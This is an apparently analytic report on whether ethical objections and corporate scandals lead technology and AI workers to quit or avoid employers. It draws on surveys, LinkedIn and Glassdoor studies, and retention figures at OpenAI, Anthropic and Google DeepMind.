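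Most people who saw a harmful decision did something about it short of leaving. About half raised it with colleagues and 47% with a manager or human resources, while 10% did nothing. Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily. These outcomes are much better than those Widder and colleagues found in their interviews with software engineers, perhaps because problems with testing are easier to fix than problems with a business model.

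Among AI workers, an even higher share, 93%, said their concerns were resolved, yet 27% of those who had seen a harmful decision left. Some may have left without reporting anything. Others may have seen several harmful decisions and left because of one, even though the company had resolved their concerns about another.

### What workers say they would do

The job site Indeed asked British technology professionals how they would react if their company had a scandal like those that had recently hit the industry, such as Facebook's Cambridge Analytica affair. Verdict reported that 23.6% said they would be prepared to quit. The figure was 36.1% among those under 24 and 9.2% among those over 45. Older workers may be less willing to quit because they care less about scandals, or because they are more likely to have a mortgage, children or a pension to consider.

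About a fifth of respondents to the same survey had worked at a company involved in a scandal, and 51.5% of those had since changed jobs. This isn't clear evidence that people act on such intentions, because we don't know how long ago the scandals happened or why people moved. At the 13% yearly turnover that Mercer found across US organisations, about half of any group of employees would leave within five years without any scandal.

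Indeed's survey in India, reported in People Matters' *What keeps the tech workforce at work in India amidst public scandals?*, found much higher numbers. Nearly 80% of respondents said they were likely to leave if their company had a technology-related problem such as a data breach or product failure. For a scandal over sexual harassment or biased hiring, 87% of women and 82% of men said the same. Three-quarters chose bias, such as senior leaders expressing political views, as one of their top reasons to quit.

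The British survey asked whether people were prepared to quit over a scandal, while the Indian one asked whether they were likely to leave over several specific problems. The two countries also had different job markets, and people may differ in how readily they agree with a survey's suggestions. The results therefore don't show that Indian engineers are over three times as principled as British ones.

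The Indian figure can't be a realistic forecast either. Product failures are common, and a company that lost most of its engineers after each one would soon run out of engineers. Also, 92% of respondents said they would be more likely to stay if the company quickly corrected its mistakes and communicated well. Many of those who said they would leave therefore seem to have been expressing disapproval rather than planning to leave.

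#### Machine-learning researchers and weapons

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey went to 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 completed at least part of it.

Each respondent considered two military uses of AI, chosen at random from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and logistics. Those who opposed other researchers working on a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it.

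Opposition to military AI depended heavily on its use. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. An engineer who objects to "military AI" may therefore not object to working on logistics software.

Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents. Fewer than 1% of the opponents said they would do nothing.

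The 31% does not show how many would leave, because the question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. A threat may also succeed, in which case the person stays. Many respondents worked at universities and may have thought their employer was unlikely to start building weapons. People who answered the survey were more likely to work in academia than those who did not respond.

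Google's Pentagon deal in 2026 gave some researchers a chance to act on similar views. Two unions wanted to represent roughly 1,000 Google DeepMind employees. If 31% of them had resigned, about 310 would have left. The BBC report that Slashdot quoted in October mentioned several people who had resigned or were leaving.

That isn't a fair test of the survey's accuracy, though. Given the contract's wording on human oversight, employees could reasonably disagree about whether it crossed the line Zhang and colleagues asked about. Some who would have resigned in 2019 may also have left Google before the deal. Still, the difference is large enough to show that it is risky to treat such answers as a forecast.

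#### Surveys from 2026

In October 2026, Mousicos reported a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency. In it, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% said they feared losing shares.

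Many also said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and nearly a quarter thought their own company overstated what its AI could do. This suggests that workers may also leave because they object to what their employer says about a product rather than to the product itself. But the survey recorded only whether workers intended to leave, and those who want a more honest employer still have to find one that is hiring.

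The 82% figure is also less alarming than it may seem. It includes people who once kept quiet about an inaccurate chatbot, and people who stay silent in a meeting may speak to their manager afterwards. The figure is compatible with Miller and Coldicutt's results, because someone can report one concern and keep quiet about another.

Technology workers in 2026 also seemed reluctant to act on a wish to leave, whatever their reason. Shepherd (2026), in *Tech workers are 'job hugging', ISACA warns, as AI reshapes their roles*, reported that ISACA, an association of IT professionals, had warned that specialists were considering moves but holding on to their jobs. Most of the surveys described above took place before the job market weakened, so the same answers today might lead to fewer resignations.

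### Unfair treatment as a separate cause

Surveys of people who have left suggest that how a company treats its own staff is more often a reason for leaving than what its products do to others. *Tech Leavers Study* (Scott, Kapor Klein and Onovakpuri, 2017) surveyed 2,006 American adults who had chosen to leave a technology job within the previous three years. Respondents could give more than one reason.

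| Reason for leaving | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | 37% |
| Looking for a better opportunity | 35% |
| Dissatisfied with the work environment | 25% |
| Recruited by another employer | 22% |
| Dissatisfied with job duties | 19% |

Unfair treatment included bullying, stereotyping, being passed over for promotion and colleagues taking credit for someone else's work. Among people who had worked for technology companies, 42% gave it as a reason, compared with 32% of those who had done technical jobs in other industries.

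The table doesn't list objections to the employer's products or customers as a reason for leaving. Someone who left over a surveillance contract might have chosen dissatisfaction with the job duties or the work environment, and someone who suffered retaliation for opposing one might have chosen unfair treatment. We therefore can't use the results to compare how many people left over ethics with how many left over unfairness.

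Miller and Coldicutt's survey allows a rough comparison. If its respondents had ten-year careers, about 5% of voluntary departures were over harm, so unfair treatment would contribute to roughly seven times as many. The comparison mixes two countries and two kinds of question, and either figure could be far off. But even if the true share of departures over harm were three times as high, unfair treatment would still contribute to more than twice as many.

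Scott and colleagues also found that 62% of their respondents said they would have stayed if the company had tried to create a more positive and respectful workplace. Researchers could adapt this question to ask whether people would have stayed if the company had dropped a particular product or contract, which would come closer to identifying ethical departures. People can be wrong about what they would have done, but their answers would help separate those who left because of an objection from those who had one but would have left anyway.

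### What job histories show

In *Seeking Greener Pastures*, published in the Academy of Management Journal in January 2026, Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe studied where people actually worked rather than relying on their memories or intentions. According to Tuck School of Business, they used LinkedIn job histories to track employees of 735 large American public companies from 2013 to 2020.

One study compared the timing of departures with the timing of stakeholder violations, which are acts of misconduct that harm people other than shareholders and are penalised by a regulator, such as pollution, customer fraud and the illegal marketing of a drug. After penalties equal to 5% of a company's annual revenue, employee turnover was 3.93% higher.

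Some violations led to a larger increase in departures. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct*, an account of the research from Cornell, reports an increase of more than 10% when a company committed a different kind of violation from before or when its violations covered more states. Departures also rose faster when penalties came close together. This may be because employees can dismiss one familiar fine as bad luck or the work of a single office more easily than they can dismiss several new kinds of misconduct.

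#### Percent or percentage points

A 3.93% increase in turnover could be relative or in percentage points. If turnover was 15% a year, a relative increase would take it to about 15.6%, while an increase of 3.93 percentage points would take it to almost 19%, with more than six times as many extra departures.

The researchers' wording suggests a relative increase, and so does their cost estimate. They calculated that penalties of this size would cost a representative company in their sample up to $10 million in replacing staff, assuming, as is common, that replacing a worker costs a year's salary. At a salary of $100,000, $10 million corresponds to 100 extra leavers. With turnover of 15%, a relative increase would produce that many at a company of about 17,000 people. A percentage-point increase would do so at a company of only about 2,500, which is small for a group of 735 large public companies.

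A relative increase means that the number of extra leavers depends on how many people normally leave.

| Normal yearly turnover | Turnover after the penalties | Extra leavers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 4 |
| 15% | 15.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 8 |

At a company with 15% turnover, 150 of every 1,000 employees would have left anyway, and about six more leave after the penalties. A 10% increase in departures, as in the more serious cases, would mean only 15 more. Tuck's article describes "huge numbers" of employees leaving Abbott Laboratories, Goldman Sachs and Occidental Petroleum after scandals, which may be true of those companies but is misleading about the average effect.

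A penalty of 5% of revenue is also very large, at $500 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the penalty, a $50 million fine for that company would add fewer than one leaver per 1,000 staff.

*To Greener Pastures They Go?*, Briscoe's summary of an earlier version of the study, reported a slightly larger increase in departures, 4.7% across 761 companies, after penalties of the same relative size. At 15% turnover, that would be about seven extra leavers per 1,000 rather than six. The small difference is reassuring, but both versions cover the same years and largely the same companies, so the earlier result doesn't independently confirm the later one.

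### Facebook's 2019 fine

In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy. The fine was roughly 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of about $56 billion. We can use DesJardine and Briscoe's result to estimate how many employees might have left because of the fine.

1. The fine was about 1.8 times as large, relative to revenue, as the 5% in their estimate. If the effect grows in proportion, turnover would rise by about 7%.
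2. Facebook had around 40,000 employees at the time. If 15% normally left each year, that would be 6,000 people.
3. A 7% increase on 6,000 is about 420 extra leavers, or just over ten per 1,000 staff.

This estimate is a prediction from an average, not a count of people who left. It assumes the effect keeps growing steadily for penalties far larger than most, which is hard to check with much confidence because such penalties are so rare. If Facebook's normal turnover was 10%, the estimate falls to 280.

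Facebook's fine was for breaking an earlier privacy settlement with the same regulator, so this was hardly a new kind of violation for the company. We therefore did not use the increase of more than 10% for new kinds of violation, which would make the estimate much higher.

An estimate that starts with the fine in July 2019 could also miss many of the departures that the scandal caused, because employees had known about Cambridge Analytica since March 2018. Those who were most upset could have left in the 16 months before the fine. They might even have seen the fine as a sign that someone was finally dealing with the problem.

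Facebook would have had little trouble replacing 420 people, since its workforce grew by about 9,000 in 2019, net of departures. The loss could still have mattered if the 420 included many of the people who understood its privacy systems, but a company-wide turnover rate doesn't measure that.

We also can't learn much from this method about the disputes over Maven, Nimbus or the race to build more powerful AI, because no regulator penalised Google for its military contracts and many of the practices that worry AI researchers are legal. A lawful contract might drive away fewer employees than unlawful conduct would, because they can disagree about whether it is wrong. It might also drive away more, because employees who object to a deliberate policy can't expect the company to correct it as a mistake.

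### Why intentions and departures differ so much

Indeed's British survey implies that about 236 of every 1,000 technology workers would be prepared to leave after a scandal, while DesJardine and Briscoe's result implies about six. Some of this gap comes from people overestimating their resolve, but the two numbers also measure different things.

Someone who answers Indeed's question probably imagines a scandal they care about. In a real company with 50,000 employees, most people have no connection with the misconduct and may barely follow the news about it. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 employees are close enough to feel responsible, and all six extra leavers come from this group. Then 12% of the group has left, which is not so far below the 18% in Miller and Coldicutt's survey or the 23.6% in Indeed's.

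That calculation probably overstates how concentrated the departures are. DesJardine and Briscoe found that people left at every level of seniority and across different incomes and locations, which suggests the effect reached well beyond the teams involved. But the calculation shows how a small change in a company's overall turnover could hide a large one in a particular department.

An imagined scandal is also clearer than a real one. When a newspaper accuses a company of misconduct, executives whom employees know and often trust may deny it, blame a few individuals or promise reforms. By the time a regulator rules, perhaps years later, the company may have replaced the managers responsible, which gives an employee who would have resigned on the first day a reason to stay.

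Leaving a job also involves sacrifices that answering a survey does not. People who wait for a suitable job or for their shares to vest may not appear in departure records until a later year, which would make a real effect look smaller than it is.

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of technology workers what they would do about a scandal and then followed their job histories. Such a study would show how many of those who said they would quit did so, and how many who expected to stay left anyway.

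### Whether records can reveal motives

Even if misconduct causes the extra departures, employees might leave for reasons other than ethics. Briscoe told Cornell's interviewer that from departures alone, "you don't know exactly what the motivations are", so he and DesJardine looked for indirect evidence.

They found that companies' ratings for culture and values on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, fell as departures rose. They also concluded that people mostly left by choice rather than because of weaker finances or worsening conditions. Briscoe interpreted this as a reaction to concerns about reputation.

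That is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't separate conscience from embarrassment. An employee who thinks the company did something wrong might rate its values poorly, but so might one who is tired of hearing about the scandal from friends. The people who write reviews may not be the ones who leave. LinkedIn profiles usually show when a job ended but not why, so the company could have dismissed some of the extra leavers over the misconduct.

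Career worries may also explain some departures. University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* describes research in which higher pay made executives more likely to make an unplanned exit after damage to their company's reputation. Andrus, one of the researchers, suggested that well-paid executives leave to protect their standing in the job market and find new jobs more easily than lower-paid executives, whose search is riskier.

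We would expect career worries to matter most for executives, since outsiders are more likely to hold them responsible. But DesJardine and Briscoe found that departures rose throughout companies, which suggests that career worries aren't the whole explanation, though junior staff may share them.

According to Cornell's account, people who left moved to companies with less misconduct in the same industry, and also to industries with less misconduct. Some may have left because they no longer wanted to work where misconduct was common, though they could also have chosen those industries for better prospects.

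All these motives would increase attrition, but only some of the departures would be over ethics. If half of the six extra leavers per 1,000 left because they objected to the misconduct, that would be three ethical departures per 1,000. The data don't show whether half is a reasonable guess.

### Whether good conduct keeps people

If workers leave companies that behave badly, they might also stay longer at companies that behave well. Rice and Schiller (2023) tested this in *When Values Align*, using online CVs and data on corporate donations. They looked at large natural disasters, which prompt companies to give more for reasons unrelated to their staffing. Simply comparing generous and less generous companies would be unreliable, because a profitable company can afford both donations and higher pay.

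Researchers found that corporate giving reduced turnover by 5.9% to 7.8%. If these are relative changes, a company with 15% turnover would keep about 9 to 12 more people per 1,000. The effect was larger among younger employees, women and people who had volunteered, even when the researchers compared employees of the same company in the same year. This suggests that employees' own values mattered, since everyone at the company saw the same donations.

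#### An experiment at a bank in Peru

*The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of cause and effect. It covers new employees at a Latin American bank (in Peru, according to Columbia Business School) with nearly 20,000 staff.

All new employees had to attend two full-day events, one about the bank's culture and one at a local branch. The researchers used data from an experiment in which the bank invited some new employees, chosen at random, to a third day. The invitation didn't explain what the day would involve. Those who attended went to a secondary school for low-income students, where each coached a student on what to do after graduating, which was about five months away.

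About ten months later, the employees the bank had invited were roughly 50% less likely to have left. That comparison includes everyone invited, even those who didn't go, so it avoids comparing people who were keen enough to attend with everyone else.

This is a very large effect for a single day. When the researchers surveyed employees a few weeks after the event, those the bank had invited thought it treated people more fairly, which helped to explain why they stayed. Identifying with the bank or sharing its values did not seem to explain it, so the effect doesn't necessarily mean that people stayed because they approved of the bank's good works.

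New employees may have seen the bank help students and concluded that it would probably treat its staff well too. After a scandal, employees could draw the opposite conclusion. An engineer who learns that her company deceived its customers may leave because she expects it to deceive her next. Her reason for leaving would be closer to unfair treatment than to a moral objection.

The effect was stronger for men than for women, the opposite of Rice and Schiller's result. Portocarrero and Burbano suggest that volunteering may have been more unusual for the men and so changed their view of the bank more. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

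New staff are probably easier to influence than people who know from years at a company how it behaves. The extra day may also have helped simply because employees got to know their colleagues. A day of volunteering probably wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company's main product is dangerous.

### When misconduct keeps people

Employees may even stay longer at a dishonest company if its dishonesty is good for business. Pierce and Snyder (2015), in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, studied private garages that tested vehicle emissions in a northern US state. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a garage that passes dirty cars can keep its customers and earn money from repairing old vehicles, while the pollution affects everyone else. The state rarely checked for cheating.

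The researchers had records of more than six million tests from 2001 to 2004. They adjusted each inspector's and garage's pass rate for the age and mileage of the cars, and classed inspectors and garages with adjusted rates above the median as lenient. Earlier research had found so much fraud that many of the lenient ones were probably cheating.

Pierce and Snyder looked at 241 inspectors who had changed garages, to separate an inspector's own habits from the influence of a new employer. They measured how lenient each inspector and each garage had been before the inspector joined, then recorded how long the inspectors stayed.

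| | Strict inspector | Lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Strict garage | 208 days | 252 days |
| Lenient garage | 239 days | 334 days |

Strict inspectors stayed 31 days longer at lenient garages than at strict ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With an adjustment for inspectors who were still in their jobs when the data ended, the risk of leaving at any given time was 27% to 40% lower at lenient garages. If people mainly left because their employer's ethics clashed with their own, strict inspectors should have left lenient garages sooner.

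The data don't show whether inspectors resigned or their garages dismissed them. Strict garages may have lost customers and had to cut jobs, and owners may have replaced strict inspectors who annoyed customers with more lenient ones. Lenient garages could probably offer steadier work. Some inspectors may also have enjoyed doing drivers a favour and thought little about the pollution.

A technology company can be in a similar position if its customers want a product that harms other people. Because the product sells, the company may be able to pay well, promote staff quickly and avoid layoffs. The comparison has limits, since software engineers generally have more choice of employer than vehicle inspectors. But when a company keeps most of its staff for years, they don't necessarily believe its work is harmless.

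Pierce and Snyder studied misconduct that was mostly profitable and unpunished, while DesJardine and Briscoe measured departures after a regulator had imposed a penalty, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Staff may tolerate misconduct while it brings in business and leave when it becomes public and expensive. If so, some of the extra departures after a penalty are of people who already knew about the misconduct but minded only once it was public. Employees who objected from the beginning may have left in the years before the fine, and their departures would be part of the company's normal turnover.

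## Whether the employer's supply of talent shrinks

A company can miss out on good engineers even if nobody resigns. Graduates may ignore its job advertisements, applicants may turn down its offers, and employees may stop recommending it to their friends. The job histories that DesJardine and Briscoe studied imply about six extra departures per 1,000 staff after very large penalties, but they exclude these losses because they cover only people who joined.

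A company can also fill every vacancy but end up with weaker staff. Suppose it gets 10,000 applicants a year and makes offers to the best 500. If 80% accept, it gets the 400 people it needs. After a scandal, applications fall by 15% to 8,500 and the acceptance rate falls to 64%, so the company has to make 625 offers to hire 400 people. It now makes offers to about one applicant in 14 instead of one in 20, so some of its new staff are people it would have rejected a year earlier.

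The effect on the company depends on who stays away. It loses little if the missing applicants are mostly people it would have turned down anyway. If they are people with several other offers, the 15% figure understates the loss.

### Job seekers after a scandal

*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019), a draft study, used records from Glassdoor, which lists jobs as well as reviews, to compare what job seekers clicked on before and after corporate scandals. The scandals included the sexual harassment allegations at Uber in February 2017 and Facebook's misuse of data in March 2018. The researchers left out accounting fraud and product recalls because those could deter job seekers by revealing that a company was in financial trouble.

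To account for seasonal and job-market changes, the researchers paired each company with similar employers, such as Amazon and Google for Facebook, and Lyft, Airbnb and Twitter for Uber. They measured the share of people who clicked on a job at a paired employer and also clicked on one at the scandal company in the same week. In the month before the scandals, this share was 3.9% overall and 4.8% among people with a master's degree, a doctorate or a similar qualification.

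| Weeks after the scandal | Fall in clicks, all job seekers | Fall in clicks, advanced degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 to 7 | 15% | 27% |
| 8 to 11 | 8% | 15% |
| 12 to 15 | 8% | 13% |
| 16 to 23 | No clear change | No clear change |

These percentages come from the study's tables. Its introduction gives a fall of 11.6% for weeks four to seven, but that figure matches the tables only for the first four weeks. Applications fell by about 30% in weeks four to seven and took slightly longer than clicks to recover.

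People with advanced degrees probably reacted more strongly because they had more employers to choose from. Among people who had searched both before and after a scandal, clicks fell by about 14%. This suggests that individuals changed their minds, and that the result doesn't come only from a change in who used the site.

The loss over a whole year is much smaller than in the worst month. Clicks fell by about 10% on average over the 16 weeks in which they were clearly lower. For a company that recruits evenly through the year, that loss is about 3% of its yearly clicks, or 5% among people with advanced degrees. A company that hires most of its graduates in the autumn could lose more if the scandal broke in September.

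The click analysis covers nearly 481,000 observations but only five scandals, at Facebook, Uber, Equifax, United Airlines and Wells Fargo. Each company counts equally, although job seekers clicked on some far more often than others. Over the whole period, about 11% of people who looked at a job at one of Uber's paired employers also looked at a job at Uber. The figure was about 4% for Facebook and under 1% for Equifax and United. A drop from 11% to 8% at Uber, with no change at the other companies, would have produced the entire average fall in weeks four to seven.

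Uber's scandal was about how it treated its own staff, so job seekers had a selfish reason to avoid the company, whatever they thought of its effect on society. The study reports no separate result for Facebook, whose scandal most resembles the disputes over AI and military contracts.

### Ratings, referrals and pay

Companies find many recruits through employee recommendations. Before the scandals, about 56% of reviewers of the companies in the Glassdoor study said they would recommend them to a friend. Seven months later, the share had fallen to 46%. Compared with other employers, the estimated fall was about 8 percentage points after four to six months, and smaller and less certain after that.

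Overall ratings also dropped, by about 0.15 stars out of five in the first three months. Employees rated the company's culture and values lower, but not their career opportunities. Part of the drop may reflect a change in who wrote reviews. The number of reviews rose by 13% among current staff and 16% among former staff, and some may have come from angry employees who would not normally post on Glassdoor but did so after the scandal.

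Lower ratings may not hurt a famous company much. Sockin and Sojourner (2023), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that higher ratings increased job applications only at smaller firms. People considering Google presumably already know a lot about it. But they may also have read about the scandal in the news, which could put them off whatever Google's rating.

We would expect a company that struggles to attract people to pay more. The 2019 draft estimated that base pay rose by 1.4% after a scandal when companies with more salary reports counted for more, and by 2.7% when every company counted equally. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a separate estimate for the first calendar year after a scandal, a rise of 3.9%, is significant. For people with postgraduate degrees, the estimated rise was about 12%.

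These figures are weak evidence about technology companies, because Macy's and Wells Fargo accounted for about 81% of the roughly 8,800 salary reports from after the scandals, and Facebook for only 79 reports.

*The Hard-To-Measure Aspects Of Firms* (Sockin, 2022), a later study using Glassdoor data, found no such rise. It found that base pay and benefits stayed the same after corporate scandals, while variable pay, such as bonuses, fell by 10%. For someone who earns a fifth of their income in bonuses, that is a 2% pay cut. So employees who leave after a scandal because they expect smaller bonuses may be right.

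Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, also found no lasting change in average salaries. They used Glassdoor data from 2008 to 2016 to study American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of accounting or auditing misconduct. Ratings fell by about a third of a standard deviation after the announcement and kept falling. Pay dropped temporarily among some groups, including young and less educated workers. Accounting fraud can leave a company short of money, so the company may be unable to raise pay even when it needs to.

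It is therefore doubtful that scandals force companies to pay more. The claim may still be true of technology companies, which pay their most valued staff largely in shares, because the base-pay figures would not include larger share grants. Industries that people consider immoral pay higher wages because of a lasting feature of the work. An employer has much less reason to raise salaries permanently over a scandal that job seekers forget within five months.

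### Refused offers at Facebook

In May 2019, CNBC reported that, according to several former Facebook recruiters, candidates had become less likely to accept the company's job offers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The recruiters said that an average of 85% of new graduates from top universities accepted full-time offers in the 2017–18 academic year, but that by December 2018 the rate was between 35% and 55%, depending on the university. Among software engineers, they said, acceptance fell from nearly 90% in late 2016 to almost 50% in early 2019.

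Facebook said the numbers were "totally wrong" and cited its high rankings as an attractive employer. It didn't publish its own acceptance rates, which could have settled the dispute. The recruiters had left the company and may have seen only part of its hiring. The December figure may also be too low, because some students would still have been deciding.

Even if the recruiters were right about the fall, the scandal may not explain all of it. Facebook's share price dropped by about 40% between July and December 2018, which made offers that included shares less attractive. The scandal contributed to the company's troubles then, but a graduate who turned down Facebook because its shares were falling didn't do so over ethics.

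Facebook kept adding employees. So did Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the two years that included Maven, Dragonfly and the walkout. Their annual reports give these totals.

| End of year | Facebook | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25,105 | 80,110 |
| 2018 | 35,587 | 98,771 |
| 2019 | 44,942 | 118,899 |

The recruiters' account is consistent with this growth. A company that wants 10,000 new people has to make about 11,800 offers if 85% accept and 20,000 if only half do. Facebook had enough money and applicants to make the extra offers, and outsiders would have seen only the growing headcount. The company was also hiring heavily in safety and security, so total growth is weak evidence of whether it got the engineers it most wanted.

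OpenAI has grown even faster through its controversies. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reported that it grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. It kept growing after Sam Altman's dismissal that November and the safety resignations of 2024. By August 2026, OpenAI's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 97% a year (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

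By then, most technology companies had little difficulty finding ordinary engineers. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm, found that hiring at 12 large technology companies was 25% below its 2019 level, and about 65% below for recent graduates. The number of experienced candidates per vacancy was the highest in a decade. When many qualified people want each job, a company can lose a tenth of its applicants with little effect on its hiring.

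The same report found that 2025 graduates of top American computer science courses were 45% less likely to get a job at one of the large companies than the class of 2022, and twice as likely to call themselves founders. The companies had cut the jobs those graduates would once have taken, so these figures are not good evidence that graduates were rejecting Big Tech.

### Retention and transfers at AI companies

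Leading AI researchers are much scarcer, so it could matter more if they prefer one employer to another. Two sets of figures show where they have been going.

The first comes from SignalFire's 2025 report. Its retention figures are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire's 2026 report gives no new retention rates for individual AI companies.

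The second comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reported its results in August 2026, including how many people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years | Average yearly loss this implies | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
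| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its retention rate is only two percentage points higher than Google DeepMind's. Pasricha reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its 80% must be based on roughly a hundred people, and the gap amounts to about two of them. Meta laid off about 21,000 staff in 2022 and 2023, so its low figure includes people it dismissed.

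The number of hires per departure depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, and each loses 100 of them in a year. One doubles in size, so it hires 1,100 people, or 11 for each departure. The other grows by 10%, so it hires 200, or two for each departure. By this ratio the second company looks far less popular, even though both lost 10% of their researchers.

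Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Slower growth alone could have caused that, even if its staff were no more likely to leave than before. Zeki's data also include stronger evidence from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where Google DeepMind's share of hires for these jobs fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the sharpest fall recorded for a major AI company in any region. Some of that fall was probably unavoidable once rivals began hiring there.

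SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

If these ratios compare raw numbers, the companies' sizes explain part of them. In late 2023, OpenAI had about 770 staff and Anthropic about 300. If the same share of each had moved to the other, about 2.6 people would have gone to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI, still well below eight. SignalFire said it had expected some of the shift because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", but called the scale striking.

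### Ethics, pay or prestige

Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and some people, such as Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon, seem to have joined it because they objected to its rivals on moral grounds. Such objections may not explain its success in hiring more generally.

The destinations of people who left Google DeepMind suggest that many left for reasons other than its ethics. Over the 12 months before August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic and 35% went to Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%), according to Zeki. Someone troubled by Google's conduct seems unlikely to consider Meta or OpenAI more ethical, especially since OpenAI also had a Pentagon contract.

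Five current and former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and shares in companies about to go public. They also described frustration about Google's position in the AI race. Someone who leaves because their employer is falling behind wants nearly the opposite of what Coxon wanted.

Another complaint was that Google DeepMind had become less of a research lab. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months so that competitors couldn't use them. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products for Google. They may reasonably feel that the company broke a promise, which is different from objecting to the harm its products do.

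Nolan's article appeared before the BBC reported in October that several people had left over military contracts, so it may understate that motive. The timing of people's moves would be a better test. If ethics mattered a great deal, the share of leavers who chose Anthropic should have jumped after Google signed its Pentagon deal in April 2026, because Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms. The published figures combine the months before and after the deal, so they can't show whether that happened.

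Pay doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position either. TechRepublic reported in 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match the salaries Meta was offering. Staff who stayed may have believed in the company's mission, expected their shares to become far more valuable, or both. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits were coming for the money.

Prestige is hard to separate from ethics or pay because successful companies tend to offer all three. A researcher who joins the company with the best models gets more computing power, brilliant colleagues and valuable shares, and can also feel good about the choice if the company is known for caution. To learn which of these mattered, we would need to know how many people would still have joined Anthropic if it had been equally successful but no more careful than its rivals.

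### When one team loses a third of its people

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, including a team of 100 that tests its products for dangerous behaviour. After a dispute about safety, 100 people leave who would otherwise have stayed.

| | Staff before | Left over the dispute | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 70 | 0.7% |
| Whole company | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

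The company's attrition rises by one percentage point, which could easily happen in an ordinary year. If each vacancy takes six months to fill, the headcount would look normal again after six months. But if each new person needs another six months to become useful, the testing team loses 30 person-years of work, or 30% of what it would have done in a year.

The team may also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. If two people understand a test and each independently has a 30% chance of leaving, the chance that both leave is 9%. With five people, the chance that all of them leave is about 0.2%. But colleagues who share an office and object to the same thing may well leave together, in which case the chance of losing both people in the first example is closer to 30%.

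#### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Something like this happened at OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. John Schulman, a cofounder who took over much of this work, left for Anthropic that August.

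Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on long-term risks had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. A loss of 14 people would be 1.8% of the 770 staff OpenAI had in late 2023, and a smaller share by the following summer, when the company was larger.

The estimate doesn't show that OpenAI's models became less safe. Safety researchers who move to product teams may catch problems there that a separate team would miss. But if several of the most experienced people in a field leave a company within months, replacing them may take a long time, because few people are as good and rivals want them too.

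OpenAI kept hiring people to make its models more capable while it was losing safety staff. Ethical objections can therefore shrink one part of a company's talent pool while the rest grows. For a company accused of moving too fast, this may make the problem worse, because the people most likely to leave over safety are often those whose job is to slow things down.

#### Specialists at Google DeepMind

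Ethics is only one cause of concentrated losses. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom (45%) have since left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his fellow authors soon followed. In July, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects over the previous year. A company can lose people after breaking up their team because the work they came for has ended.

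Figures on specialists are also easy to misread when they compare percentages rather than numbers of people. Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) at Google DeepMind, because 19.2% of recent leavers had this expertise but only 15.6% of recent joiners did. However, the company was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. The company could still be worse off if the 19 included people who had led its main projects.

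### Companies that leavers founded

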